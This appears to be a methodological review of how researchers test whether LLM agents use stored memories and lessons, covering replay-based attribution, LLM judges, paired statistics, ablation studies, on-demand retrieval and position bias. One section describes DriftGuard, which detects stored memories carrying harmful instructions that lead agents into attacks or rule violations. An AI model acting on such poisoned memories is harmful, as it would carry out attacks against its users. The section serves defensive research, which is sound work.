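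Some behaviour, such as the quality of advice, has no simple check, so researchers use another model to judge it. The judge can then affect the result, because its verdicts on the same answer can vary and can depend on features such as the answer's length. Shah prefers fixed rules for any result that people need to trust.

The investigator has to choose the measure before seeing the results, because trying five unrelated measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm.

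### DriftGuard: three paired replays and a vote

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to find stored memories that lead an agent into harmful actions. The results serve as training labels for a smaller model that flags such memories without replay. At each step the agent receives four memories. The procedure restores the state before the action and runs two versions to the end of the task, one with the original memories and one in which GPT-5.6 Sol has rewritten a single memory to remove harmful instructions and keep the useful facts. Both versions have the same tools, files and seed. The procedure creates three such pairs for each memory because retrieval and memory order can still vary.

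GPT-5.6 Sol then extracts the first executable decision from each run and writes it in a fixed format, with fields for the tool, its arguments, the required calls and their order, and the intended output. Ordinary software compares the fields, and any relevant difference counts as a change of action. Three further labels record whether the rewrite stopped a successful attack, stopped a violation of the task's rules, or turned a failed task into a success. Each of the four labels is assessed separately and counts only if the event occurs in at least two of the three pairs.

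On one benchmark, the trained detector scored 0.582 with one pair per memory and 0.614 with three, where 1 is perfect and random ranking scores about 0.11. Using four or five pairs did not improve the score further. This suggests three pairs are enough to train that detector, but they are weak evidence about any single memory.

The vote filters out rare chance differences, but it cannot replace control comparisons between unedited runs, which the procedure lacks. If two unedited runs would differ in their first action 40% of the time, and the pairs vary independently, the vote would report a change for 35% of the memories that have no effect. The two coding runs that diverged after 93 tokens were both unedited, but they would count as a change of action because their first searches had different arguments. A shared seed lowers the false-positive rate by an unknown amount. The vote also misses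 weak effects. If a memory changes the first action in 30% of pairs, the vote detects it only 22% of the time.

The labels for attacks, violations and task recovery have a similar problem because they count changes in one direction only. If an attack succeeds in half of all runs regardless of a memory, it will succeed in the original run and fail in the edited one in a quarter of pairs. The reverse will happen in another quarter, so comparing the two counts would show that the apparent effect is chance. The four memories at a step also share one original run in each repetition, so an unusual original run can make all four look influential.

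GPT-5.6 Sol can introduce errors in both of its roles. As the rewriter, it may remove a useful fact along with the harmful instruction, and the missing fact may then be what changes the agent's behaviour. As the extractor, it may record `--serial` as an argument in one run and leave it inside the command in the other, so the software would report a change between two identical commands. Under the extraction instructions, a clearly stated plan also counts as a decision, so a plan that the agent later dropped could be recorded as its first action. An investigator can estimate the extraction errors by having people check a sample and by extracting the same run twice.

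Pan and colleagues discard a pair of runs if the rewrite fails to remove the suspected instruction or damages the rest of the memory. They acknowledge that this decision may depend on how the runs turned out. If a reviewer is more likely to call a rewrite ineffective when behaviour stays the same, the remaining pairs will exaggerate the effect of memories. Judging the rewrite before either run starts would avoid this bias.

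### ConMem: separate judges of quality and memory use

*ConMem* tests a candidate memory on three constructed requests, generating one response to each with the memory and one without it. A quality judge receives the request, the earlier conversation and both responses in random order. It is not given the memory or told which response was generated with it. It chooses the better response or declares a tie.

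A second judge, the attribution auditor, receives the memory and labels showing which response had access to it. It assesses whether the model used the memory, whether this changed the response, and whether the result was useful, unnecessary, risky or neutral. Because a response can be better by luck, a memory earns credit only if the auditor attributes a useful change to it and the quality judge also prefers the response that had it. Any risk or unnecessary use that the auditor attributes to the memory counts against it.

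On 1,079 memories that users had marked as worth storing or not, *ConMem* matched 75.2% of the users' decisions. This fell to 72.6% without the quality judge and to 55.1% without the auditor. Storing every memory would have matched 72.2%, because users marked most memories as worth storing. If accuracy on the memories users wanted and on those they rejected counts equally, storing everything scores 50% and *ConMem* 64.2%, so the method has some value but still stores many memories that users rejected.

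The auditor has to judge whether the memory had an effect from one response with it and one without, so it cannot see how much responses vary when the memory is absent. Suppose the memory records that a user is vegetarian, and only the response with the memory suggests a lentil dish. The auditor may attribute the suggestion to the memory, even though the model might suggest lentils in a third of its responses without it. Knowing which response had the memory makes this mistake more likely. To check for it, an evaluator could give the auditor two responses generated without the memory, tell it that one had access, and count how often it still reports an effect.

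The quality judge is only partly blind. A response that mentions a personal detail missing from the request reveals that it drew on memory, and the judge may prefer it because it seems attentive. In the main experiment, Qwen3.8-Max wrote the requests and the responses and also judged them, so the same misunderstanding could affect every stage. Using temperature 0 and a fixed seed doesn't prevent this, because it can make the same error repeatable. When *ConMem* used GPT-5.6 Sol in all these roles, the share of memories with a total score of zero rose from 18% to 42%. How often a memory appears to have no net effect therefore depends heavily on the model.

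### How large an effect the test can detect

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds on 53 of 100 tasks. The standard error describes how far such a result typically falls from the true rate. For a success rate p on n tasks it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.53 × 0.47 / 100) ≈ 0.05

or 5 percentage points. If the edited agent runs on a separate set of 100 tasks, its rate has a similar error. The standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), about 7 points, and a difference must reach roughly 14 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. If an edit truly lowers success by 10 points, this experiment will detect it only about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten takes about 390 tasks for each version.

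Running both versions on the same tasks makes smaller differences detectable, because a hard task is hard for both. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the smallest significant difference between two models on a benchmark of 164 programming problems. It is 11 points if the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, 8 points if it pairs their results by problem, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages many answers to each problem.

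Averaging works because there are two sources of noise. One is the choice of tasks, and the other is random variation between runs of the same task. With N tasks and K runs of each version on every task, the standard error of the paired difference is

√((T + R / K) / N)

where T is the variance of the true effect across tasks and R is the variance that reruns add to a single pair. More reruns shrink only the second term. Wang finds that R is usually larger than T when comparing models, so reruns are often worthwhile. But 20 tasks with five runs each are not equivalent to 100 different tasks. An investigator studying a single incident can put the whole budget into rerunning that one task, because the question does not extend to others.

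### When tasks change in both directions

Now suppose both versions run once on the same 100 tasks, with these results:

| | Edited agent succeeds | Edited agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Original agent succeeds** | 41 | 12 |
| **Original agent fails** | 10 | 37 |

The score falls by 2 points, from 53 to 51, but the outcome changes on 22 tasks. The score alone would suggest that the edit hardly mattered, and the 22 changes alone would suggest that it mattered a great deal. Either conclusion could be wrong, because outcomes also change between reruns with no edit. The results of Bjarnason and colleagues imply that, in five unedited attempts at each task, one agent would succeed at least once and fail at least once on 37% of tasks, and a more consistent agent would do so on 27%.

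The investigator therefore has to run the original agent on the 100 tasks again. If the two unedited runs disagree on 20 tasks, 22 changes are no evidence of an effect. If they disagree on only 4, the edit probably helps on some tasks and hurts on others. With several runs of each version, the investigator can use a permutation test to check whether chance explains the differences. For each task, the investigator squares the difference between the two success rates, then adds up the squares, so that gains and losses cannot cancel. The test shuffles the labels "original" and "edited" among the runs of each task thousands of times and recalculates the total each time. If few shuffles give a total as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for the differences.

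McNemar's test, the standard paired test for outcomes of this kind, measures only whether the changes lean in one direction. It leaves out the 78 tasks with the same result. If the edit has no overall effect, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would then occur 83% of the time, so there is no sign of an overall decline. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 5, also 22 changes, would occur less than 2% of the time. The test can't be used to determine whether 22 changes are more than chance would produce.

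### Showing that an edit made little difference

A non-significant result doesn't show that the edit had no effect. In the 22-task example, the standard error of the paired difference is 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 7, so the deletion could have been harmful, harmless or helpful.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the edit has an effect large enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. Before the experiment, the investigator chooses the largest effect that would be too small to matter, say 5 points in either direction. The edit counts as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside that range, which amounts to two tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. Here the interval runs from −9.7 to +5.7, so the experiment has shown neither a difference nor equivalence. If the results stayed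 in the same proportions, the investigator would need about 660 tasks to claim equivalence. That claim would cover only the average score, and a note could still help on some tasks and harm others.

The forum post *Does doubling a user profile change the effect of an instruction* describes a small experiment in which GPT-5.2 received a user profile and an instruction to use saved memories only when they were directly relevant. The experiment tested whether the instruction worked differently when the profile had twice as many memories. On 200 questions that tempted the model to defer to a user's mistaken beliefs, the instruction cut the failure rate by 16.5 percentage points with the original profiles and by 18.5 with the doubled ones. The difference was 2 points, with a 97.5% interval from −7.5 to +12, so the experiment couldn't show whether doubling the profile changed the instruction's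 effect. Because this estimate is a difference between two differences, it includes the noise from four failure rates.

More questions would have narrowed the interval but left two problems in the design. The added memories had content of their own and also changed the position of the old ones, so even a large difference would not have been due to the number of memories alone. The judge, Kimi-K2-Thinking, also scored every answer using the doubled profile, which included memories that GPT-5.2 did not have when it answered from the shorter one. When the judge rescored the same answers with the doubled profile instead of the original, their failure rate rose from 57% to 58% on these questions and from 15% to 18% on 100 others that required personal information. The second increase was larger than the 2-point effect that the experiment was meant to measure.

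## What happened when researchers disrupted agents' stored experience

Zhao and colleagues edited the stored experience of agents in four memory systems and measured how often the agents then completed their tasks. They concluded that agents consistently depend on raw experience but often disregard or misinterpret condensed experience, even when it is the only experience they receive. If so, the short lessons that a supervisor can most easily read and correct have little influence on the agent's behaviour. The evidence on raw records is strong, although people, not agents, wrote some of those records. The results for condensed lessons could mean that agents ignore the lessons, or that they follow them and gain on some tasks what they lose on others.

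### Four memory systems and nine sets of tasks

Each system gives the agent a different mixture of records and lessons.

| System | What the agent receives | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | Records of similar successful tasks, and a list of lessons | HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), WebShop (purchases in a simulated shop) |
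| Dynamic Cheatsheet | Earlier questions with the agent's answers, and a short sheet of heuristics and code fragments | AIME 2024 and Game of 24 (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (science and engineering) |
| ReasoningBank | Lessons only | WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) |
| G-Memory | Records and lessons shared by a team of agents | FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), ALFWorld |

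Zhao and colleagues emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the condensed lessons, corrupted them, or replaced them with irrelevant remarks or filler. Each set, and each of the four WebArena sites, has 100 to 200 tasks, so an edit usually has to change the success rate by at least 10 points to be distinguishable from chance.

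The paper's abstract gives the number of language models as 13, while its set-up section gives it as 10. The appendices add results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which may account for the difference. Different systems ran with different models, so neither figure means that every model was tested with every edit.

### Large effects from raw records

Success rates fell most with G-Memory on ALFWorld's 134 tasks. With Qwen3-235B, replacing the agents' reference records with unrelated ones cut the success rate from 78.4% to 47.8%. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the execution records, which come from the agents' earlier work, cut it from 75.4% to 47.0%. Each drop is about five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

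It is less clear what the drops show about an agent's own history. People wrote the reference records, so the larger drop shows that the agents depend on worked examples, whoever produced them. When Zhao and colleagues emptied the execution records with Qwen3-235B, success fell by only 6.8 points, or nine tasks, which could be chance. Shuffling can also lower success by leading the agent to imitate the disordered record, so the right way to measure how much GPT-5.2 gained from intact records is to compare them with empty ones.

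Raw records and lessons also serve different purposes in the input. In *ExpeL*, a paper by a different team, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) add lessons to the task description and use the retrieved records as worked examples. ALFWorld accepts only certain commands, such as "heat a with b". An agent without a worked example may fail because it phrases its commands wrongly, even if it knows that food goes in the microwave. The online shop's full record of its first session would likewise show the exact command that ran the tests, whereas the note gives only the flag. An unrelated record partly controls for this if it comes from the same environment and makes sense, because it keeps the command format.

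In the original ExpeL results, raw records did not consistently outperform lessons. On HotpotQA, the agent succeeded on 36% of tasks with lessons alone and 31% with records alone. On ALFWorld, the figures were 50% and 55%. Differences of this size could be due to chance, but they give no sign that the agent disregarded its lessons.

### Small effects from condensed lessons

The G-Memory agents solved one fewer task when filler replaced their lessons, falling from 78.4% to 77.6%. The same agents solved 41 fewer when given unrelated reference records. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ExpeL on 100 HotpotQA questions, scored 53% with its original lessons and between 47% and 56% with edited versions. Zhao and colleagues report much larger changes when they edited the raw records.

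An agent that has a detailed record of a similar task may not need the lesson. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, which supplies lessons but no records. Each entry contains a title, a one-sentence description and a short text with the distilled advice (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The system adds the retrieved entries to the agent's instructions. Removing the lessons lowered success, but replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or filler text hardly lowered it, and on some sites the agents did slightly better with the damaged text. The pattern was similar for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3.

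This is odd if lessons work by giving advice, because a row of punctuation gives none. Having a memory section may make the agent work more carefully, whatever the section contains. Or the empty section may do harm, in which case a run without the heading or lessons would do better than one with the empty heading.

Ouyang and colleagues found a clear benefit from the same system. On about 680 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, their agent succeeded on 40.5% with no memory, 42.1% with a system that stores raw records, and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank also outperformed both alternatives with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain over no memory doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, since it could come from having any text in that position. The gain over raw records is harder to explain that way, because the agent had a memory section in both cases. But ReasoningBank,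 unlike the raw-record system, learns from failures as well as successes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of condensing.

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) cleans up one pool of successful and failed runs into step-by-step procedures, then distils those procedures into reusable skills. Any difference in success between agents with procedures and agents with skills must then come from the form of the experience, or from details lost in the distilling. Counterfactual edits to such matched pairs would allow a fairer comparison of raw and condensed experience than edits to two kinds of text with different content.

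### Tasks where neither kind mattered

Zhao and colleagues also ran ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two other sets of questions that require several facts. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Edit | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Raw, emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
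| Raw, shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Raw, unrelated | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Condensed, emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Condensed, corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Condensed, irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Condensed, filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No edit changed the score by more than 7 points, and a change of about 14 would be needed for significance in an analysis that ignores that the same questions were used before and after the edit. On MuSiQue, all seven edits lowered the larger model's score, and six of them raised the smaller model's. Chance is a likelier explanation than damaged memory helping one model and hurting the other, which would have no obvious reason. Each model's seven edited scores are compared with the same original score, which may have been high by luck for the larger model and low by luck for the smaller one.

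Zhao and colleagues infer that the models already know enough to answer such questions. This is plausible, but the sample is too small to rule out a loss of several points, and the explanation doesn't fit all of their results. They list HotpotQA, whose questions are much like those in the table, among the tasks on which edits have little effect. Yet they also report that removing raw records substantially lowered HotpotQA scores with Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

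### Looking for the cause inside the model

Zhao and colleagues give three explanations for the weak effect of lessons: the models' prior knowledge, lessons that are often vague or unsuited to the task, and the models' bias towards other parts of their input. They tested the third explanation on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They divided ExpeL's input on ALFWorld into system instructions, condensed lessons, raw records and the current run so far, and estimated how much each part contributed to the model's output.

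They call the method Integrated Gradients. In its standard form, it follows the output as the input changes gradually from a neutral baseline to the real text, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs. Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper approximation. A model represents each token i as a list of numbers eᵢ. Let L be the loss, which is high when the model gives the output a low probability. The score for a part S of the input is

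score(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖

where the sum covers all tokens in S, and |S| is their number. The term ‖∂L/∂eᵢ‖ measures how steeply the loss changes when the numbers for token i change very slightly. The justification for the shortcut is earlier work that found a strong correlation between this quantity and a score based on the model's attention.

Condensed lessons scored low in every layer, raw records scored moderately, and the current run dominated the later layers. The pattern was the same at all model sizes. When Zhao and colleagues emptied the lessons, the score of the remaining placeholder rose in the early and middle layers and then fell. An empty section is therefore not neutral for the model, which supports the suspicion that emptying the lessons is a poor substitute for having none.

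These scores are weaker evidence than the edits because they measure the effect of a tiny change rather than a deletion. Suppose a lesson has raised the probability of an action to 0.999. A slight change to the lesson would hardly affect that probability, so the lesson would score close to zero, even if deleting it would lower the probability to 0.4. Averaging over tokens adds to the problem. In the note about the shop's tests, the flag takes up only one or two tokens, so the rest of the sentence would dilute a high score for them.

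Timing matters even more, because Zhao and colleagues calculated the scores only for the last input, just before the agent's final action. If a lesson shaped the agent's plan at the start, its effect is by then part of the current run and is counted as the run's influence, not the lesson's. For example, the shop's agent runs its tests with `--serial` at step nine and might finish by reporting to the user. The note would score low at the reporting step whether or not it had determined the test command.

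### Lessons that agents followed to a wrong answer

To examine the quality of the lessons, Zhao and colleagues collected WebArena tasks on which an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them. They sorted most of these failures into three groups. In the first, lessons distracted the agent from the user's request. In the second, the agent relied on lessons that contained outdated assumptions about a website. In the third, the agent drew a conclusion too early and skipped a check.

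One user asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent had a lesson against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It cited the lesson, skipped the details and reported $2,126.32. In the run without lessons, it opened the details of a different order and gave the correct figure, $365.42. Another user wanted a list of Anker chargers. The agent saw only unrelated products, cited a lesson about incomplete search results and told the user there were none. Without lessons, it pressed Enter after typing the brand name and found several.

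In both cases the agent explicitly applied condensed advice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents ignore it. Zhao and colleagues allow for this in their summary by saying that agents "disregard or misinterpret" lessons, but these are different faults. Changing a lesson may alter the behaviour of an agent that misinterprets it, but not of one that disregards it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), a paper on checking lessons before an agent stores them, treats the quality of experience and its influence on behaviour as separate concerns, whereas Zhao and colleagues measure both with the same success rate.

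The printed percentages also allow a rough estimate of how common such failures were. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the shopping site, 45.2% were distraction, 32.3% overreliance and 22.6% premature conclusions, which is possible only with at least 31 failures. The same arithmetic gives at least 22 failures on the content-management site, 15 on Reddit and 16 on the map site, for a total of at least 84 on 584 tasks. If each task ran once, adding lessons therefore turned success into failure on at least 14% of tasks. Since lessons raised average success overall, even more tasks must have gone from failure to success, so the outcome would differ on more than a quarter of all tasks.

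Many of those changes may be due to chance. The refund agent answered about the wrong order, which skipping the details page does not by itself explain. In the printed example of a premature conclusion, the agent never mentions a lesson. The appendix lists a temperature of 0.7 for ReasoningBank's agent but also describes its token selection as greedy, which normally means temperature 0, so it is hard to guess how much two unedited runs would differ. Reruns with the same lessons would show how many of the changes are due to chance. Without them, the failures are weak evidence that lessons mislead agents, and the stable averages are equally weak evidence that agents ignore them.

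The tests with corrupted lessons are also inconclusive, because most of the advice in those lessons is still readable. The filler and irrelevant text are better tests. They also had little effect on average performance, but gains on some tasks could have cancelled out losses on others.

### An edit that would decide between the readings

A better test would reverse a lesson and count the action it concerns. In the refund task, the original lesson tells the agent to skip the order details if the total is visible. The reversed lesson would tell it to always open them before quoting an amount. The investigator would run the agent many times with each lesson, with a paraphrase of the original, and with filler of the same length, and record how often it opens the details.

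If the agent opens the details equally often in all four conditions, it is ignoring the lesson, at least for this decision. If it opens them more often with the reversed lesson than with the original, and the paraphrase matches the original, the lesson drives the action. Success could still be the same in all conditions, because opening the details helps with some orders and wastes steps on others. If every kind of text, including filler, changes the agent's behaviour compared with a run with no memory section, the agent is responding to the presence of the section.

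The same test could explain why raw and condensed experience affect agents differently. The investigator would write the advice both as a rule and as a short record in which an agent opens the details and finds the shipping fee, and put both in the same part of the input. If the record still changes the agent's action more than the rule does, the difference comes from the form of the advice rather than from the records' role as worked examples.

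*Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which thirteen agents spent 30 hours in a simulated world and kept notes in memory files. One of the later goals was to build as many towers as possible. The world supplied 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but almost all the agents had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough broke it into more blocks. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and compared the edited agent with its unedited version over five runs on each of four goals. The average number of towers fell from six to two, while the scores on the other goals stayed the same.

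The agent could build exactly two towers without making new blocks, so the loss closely matches the erased knowledge. The agent had also learned the technique in that world and could not easily have guessed it. Because the edit covered both general knowledge and records of past events, the result can't show which mattered, and five runs could miss moderate changes on the other goals. But it shows that removing specific stored text can remove a specific ability, a loss that an average over unrelated tasks would easily hide.

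### Giving agents experience only when they ask for it

In *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggested that agents might use experience better if it arrived when they needed it. They tested this with a method called ExpWeaver, which adds an instruction that lets the agent request help by writing a marker in its reasoning. The marker triggers retrieval, and the agent sees the result before choosing its next action. ExpWeaver does not change the contents of the memory store or how the system creates and updates them.

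The experiments compared ExpWeaver with providing no experience, providing it once at the start, and providing it at every step. They covered seven models and four memory systems (ReasoningBank, G-Memory and two others that store workflows and skills). ExpWeaver had the highest success rate in nearly all settings. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning, ExpWeaver ended 5.3 points above providing experience at the start and 8.0 points above providing it at every step.

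In one example, an agent is shopping for a black T-shirt and doesn't know whether it must choose a size, which the user never specified. It asks for help and receives a lesson telling it to select every option before buying. It then picks the colour and a size, and gets full marks. The agent tended to ask for help when it was uncertain about its next words, as measured by how widely its probabilities were spread across tokens.

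Zhao and colleagues used two edits to test whether the retrieved text caused the gains. One kept the agent's requests but returned nothing. The other supplied experience at random moments, about as often as the agent had requested it. The table shows percentage success on ALFWorld, averaged over three runs.

| Model and memory system | Text at requested moments | Nothing at requested moments | Text at random moments |
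|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ReasoningBank | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, G-Memory | 83.3 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, G-Memory | 88.8 | 85.8 | 81.3 |

Across all 12 comparisons, including those on WebShop and HotpotQA, returning nothing lowered success by 1.3 to 8.0 points. Half of these comparisons used ReasoningBank, which supplies only condensed lessons, so they suggest that agents do use lessons when they ask for them. In 10 of the 12, agents did worse when given text at random moments than when given no text. Agents that ignored lessons would not do worse for receiving them unless the interruption itself was harmful, which could be tested by inserting filler at the same moments.

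At least one of the differences is too large for the edit alone to have caused. With G-Memory on WebShop, Qwen3-32B made only 0.04 requests for experience per task, so it received any in about 4% of tasks at most. Even if all of those tasks went from a perfect score to zero, the average would fall by about 4 points. It fell by 6.0 when the requests returned nothing, and by 7.8 with text at random moments. Some of the difference must come from chance or something else that changed between the runs, and other comparisons in the set may have the same problem.

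The number of requests also varied greatly between models. With ReasoningBank, Qwen3-32B made an average of 2.17 requests per ALFWorld task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 0.82. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.00, to two decimal places, on ALFWorld, WebShop and HotpotQA. In these settings, GPT-5.2 with ExpWeaver was in effect an agent without memory, so any advantage over receiving lessons at the start came from omitting the lessons or from the different instructions. Zhao and colleagues interpret the low counts as a sign that stronger models need less help. However, the counts measure only how often a model requested lessons, and a model can fail to request one that would have changed its answer.

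## Why delivered text often goes unused

Zhao and colleagues suspected that condensed lessons have weak effects partly because models favour other parts of their input. Research on long inputs tests the simpler question of whether a model uses a passage known to be in its input. In 2023, this depended heavily on the passage's position. Position now matters less, but text that resembles the needed passage can still mislead current models. Agents also leave notes unused for reasons unrelated to position.

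### Position, length and similar text

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave language models 2,655 questions from real Google searches, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, which a search system had ranked as the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers then moved the answer passage to different positions. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced this curve with 20 passages:

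| Position of the answer passage | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

The model answered 88.3% of questions correctly when it received only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when it received no passages. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally favoured the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did worse with text at the start than in the middle.

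The effect of position is much smaller in recent models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same layout of 20 documents and five positions. On 500 English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Two points is about ten questions, and the best of five scores will usually exceed the worst by a few questions even if position has no effect. The gap was still 6.8 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Scores varied less across positions when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering.

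Part of the improvement may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues used random documents as distractors, and Liu and colleagues point out that a model can often pick out the answer among random documents using simple cues, such as words shared with the question. But the 2023 models showed a position effect even with random distractors, so the newer models probably have improved.

Models can still fail to use text when similar text surrounds it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of solved maths problems, unanswered maths problems or unrelated prose. With 64,000 tokens of solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash answered 96% of the test problems correctly when they came last and 8% when they were in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell only from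 100% to 68%, and three other new models changed by 4 points or less. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, however, all four new models did much worse on test problems in the middle, even with short inputs. The table shows the percentage solved at 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Problem last | Problem in the middle | Problem in the middle, repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 64 | 96 |
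| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 68 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98 | 78 | 98 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 44 | 100 |

Each figure is based on 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are 20 points or more. Position may not be the cause, because a model surrounded by unanswered problems also has to work out which one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot fully separate the two effects. At 8,000 tokens, unrelated prose did almost no harm to the five older models they tested with it. A memory store is closer to the condition with unanswered problems, because it often delivers many notes in the same format on related subjects.

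In this experiment, length lowered performance only slightly when the problem came last. All nine models solved at least 86% of previously solved problems at every length. But they didn't need any information from the long text, whereas an agent may have to find a note in it. Xu and colleagues cite Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), who concluded that length alone lowers performance even when retrieval is perfect.

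The small position gaps in Li and colleagues' test also don't show that a model will connect a task with a note that shares no words with it. To apply the `--serial` note to the rounding error, for example, the model must recognise that fixing the error involves running the tests. Zhang and colleagues list a 2025 benchmark, NoLiMa, that tests models on long inputs where matching words is not enough.

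*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a finding by Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) that position bias becomes marginal in practical retrieval because misleading text can also occupy the favoured positions. Moving a useful note to the top of the input may therefore help little if an outdated note ends up beside it.

### When a note contradicts the model's own knowledge

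A model can also rely on its parametric knowledge instead of the delivered text. Suppose the shop's repository requires the command `make check`, and the agent has a note with this instruction. The model probably saw many more Python projects that use `pytest` during training, so it may run `pytest` despite the note.

Delivered text can also stop a model from giving a correct answer it could give without the text. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered fewer questions correctly with the answer passage in tenth place than with no passages. With the passages, it must therefore have missed at least 2.3% of all the questions, or about 60, that it could answer from its weights. The distractors may have misled it. The instruction to use only the search results may also have made it less likely to answer from its weights.

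To measure the effect of a conflict between a note and a model's habit, an investigator can compare two notes of the same length in the same position. One requires `make check` for running tests, and the other sets a value about which the model has no expectation, such as the name of a log file. Runs without either note show whether the model habitually types `pytest`. If the agent then follows the log-file note in 95% of runs and the `make check` note in 60%, the 35-point difference suggests that the habit is overriding the note, because poor attention to notes in general would have lowered both rates.

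Knowledge in a model's weights cannot contradict facts the model has no way of knowing, such as the refund amounts in Mishra and Mishra's tasks. Agents still fail to use many of those facts, so contradictory knowledge is not the only reason delivered text goes unused.

### Thousands of coding runs with no gain from memory

Xu and colleagues measured non-use on realistic work using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A coding agent based on gpt-6-luna worked through the tasks in a fixed order, four times without memory and four times with each of four memory configurations. This produced 8,000 runs with memory and 2,000 without.

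| Memory configuration | Change in success (points) | Relevant entries left unused | Share of these that were new to the agent | Deliveries repeating text still in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | +0.40 | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| Mem0, project memory | −0.20 | 77% | 48% | 78% |
| Mem0, project and shared memory | −0.25 | 80% | 49% | 78% |
| TencentDB | −0.30 | 75% | 90% | 88% |

The agent solved 73.0% of tasks without memory. The 95% confidence intervals for the four changes in this rate all lie between −1.55 and +1.50 points, so a large average effect is unlikely for this agent on these tasks. The two Mem0 configurations were the same in practice because the agent never requested the shared memory.

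Most delivered entries had nothing to do with the task. The judge rated 172,194 entries and found that the agent had acted on 714, or 0.4%. It rated 421 of these helpful and 16 harmful, and could not determine the effect of 213. Much of the wasted text was repeated. In Mem0, 68% of the delivered tokens were copies of entries the agent could still see. But repetition does not explain why relevant entries went unused, since around half or more of these contained something new.

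Success rates could hardly have shown which entries were helpful. Without memory, the agent solved 328 of the tasks in all four attempts and 104 in none, which leaves 68 tasks where a little help could easily change the result. The judge found helpful use in 383 runs, but 260 of them were on tasks the agent always solved without memory. Another 79 were on tasks it never solved without memory, and 73 of those runs still failed.

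The changes in outcome were also mostly unrelated to memory use. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task on which all four attempts without memory had failed, but the judge found helpful use of the memory in only 6 of them. In 87 runs, an agent with memory failed a task that it had always solved without memory, and the judge found harmful use in 1. A set of runs with memory differed from a set without memory on about as many tasks as two sets without memory differed from each other.

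### How the judge decided

In MemUse, Xu and colleagues' method for judging memory use from the log, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash served as the judge. It counts an entry as acted on in three situations:

- The agent's action uses a specific detail that only the entry supplied.
- The agent explicitly credits the entry for an action.
- The agent abandons a recorded plan immediately after receiving the entry and does what the entry specifies.

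If the agent only mentions an entry, the judge marks it as referenced. If a preview leads the agent to open the full text, the judge marks the preview as selected and assesses the full text separately. The table lists an entry as unused if the judge found none of these signs and no action of uncertain origin.

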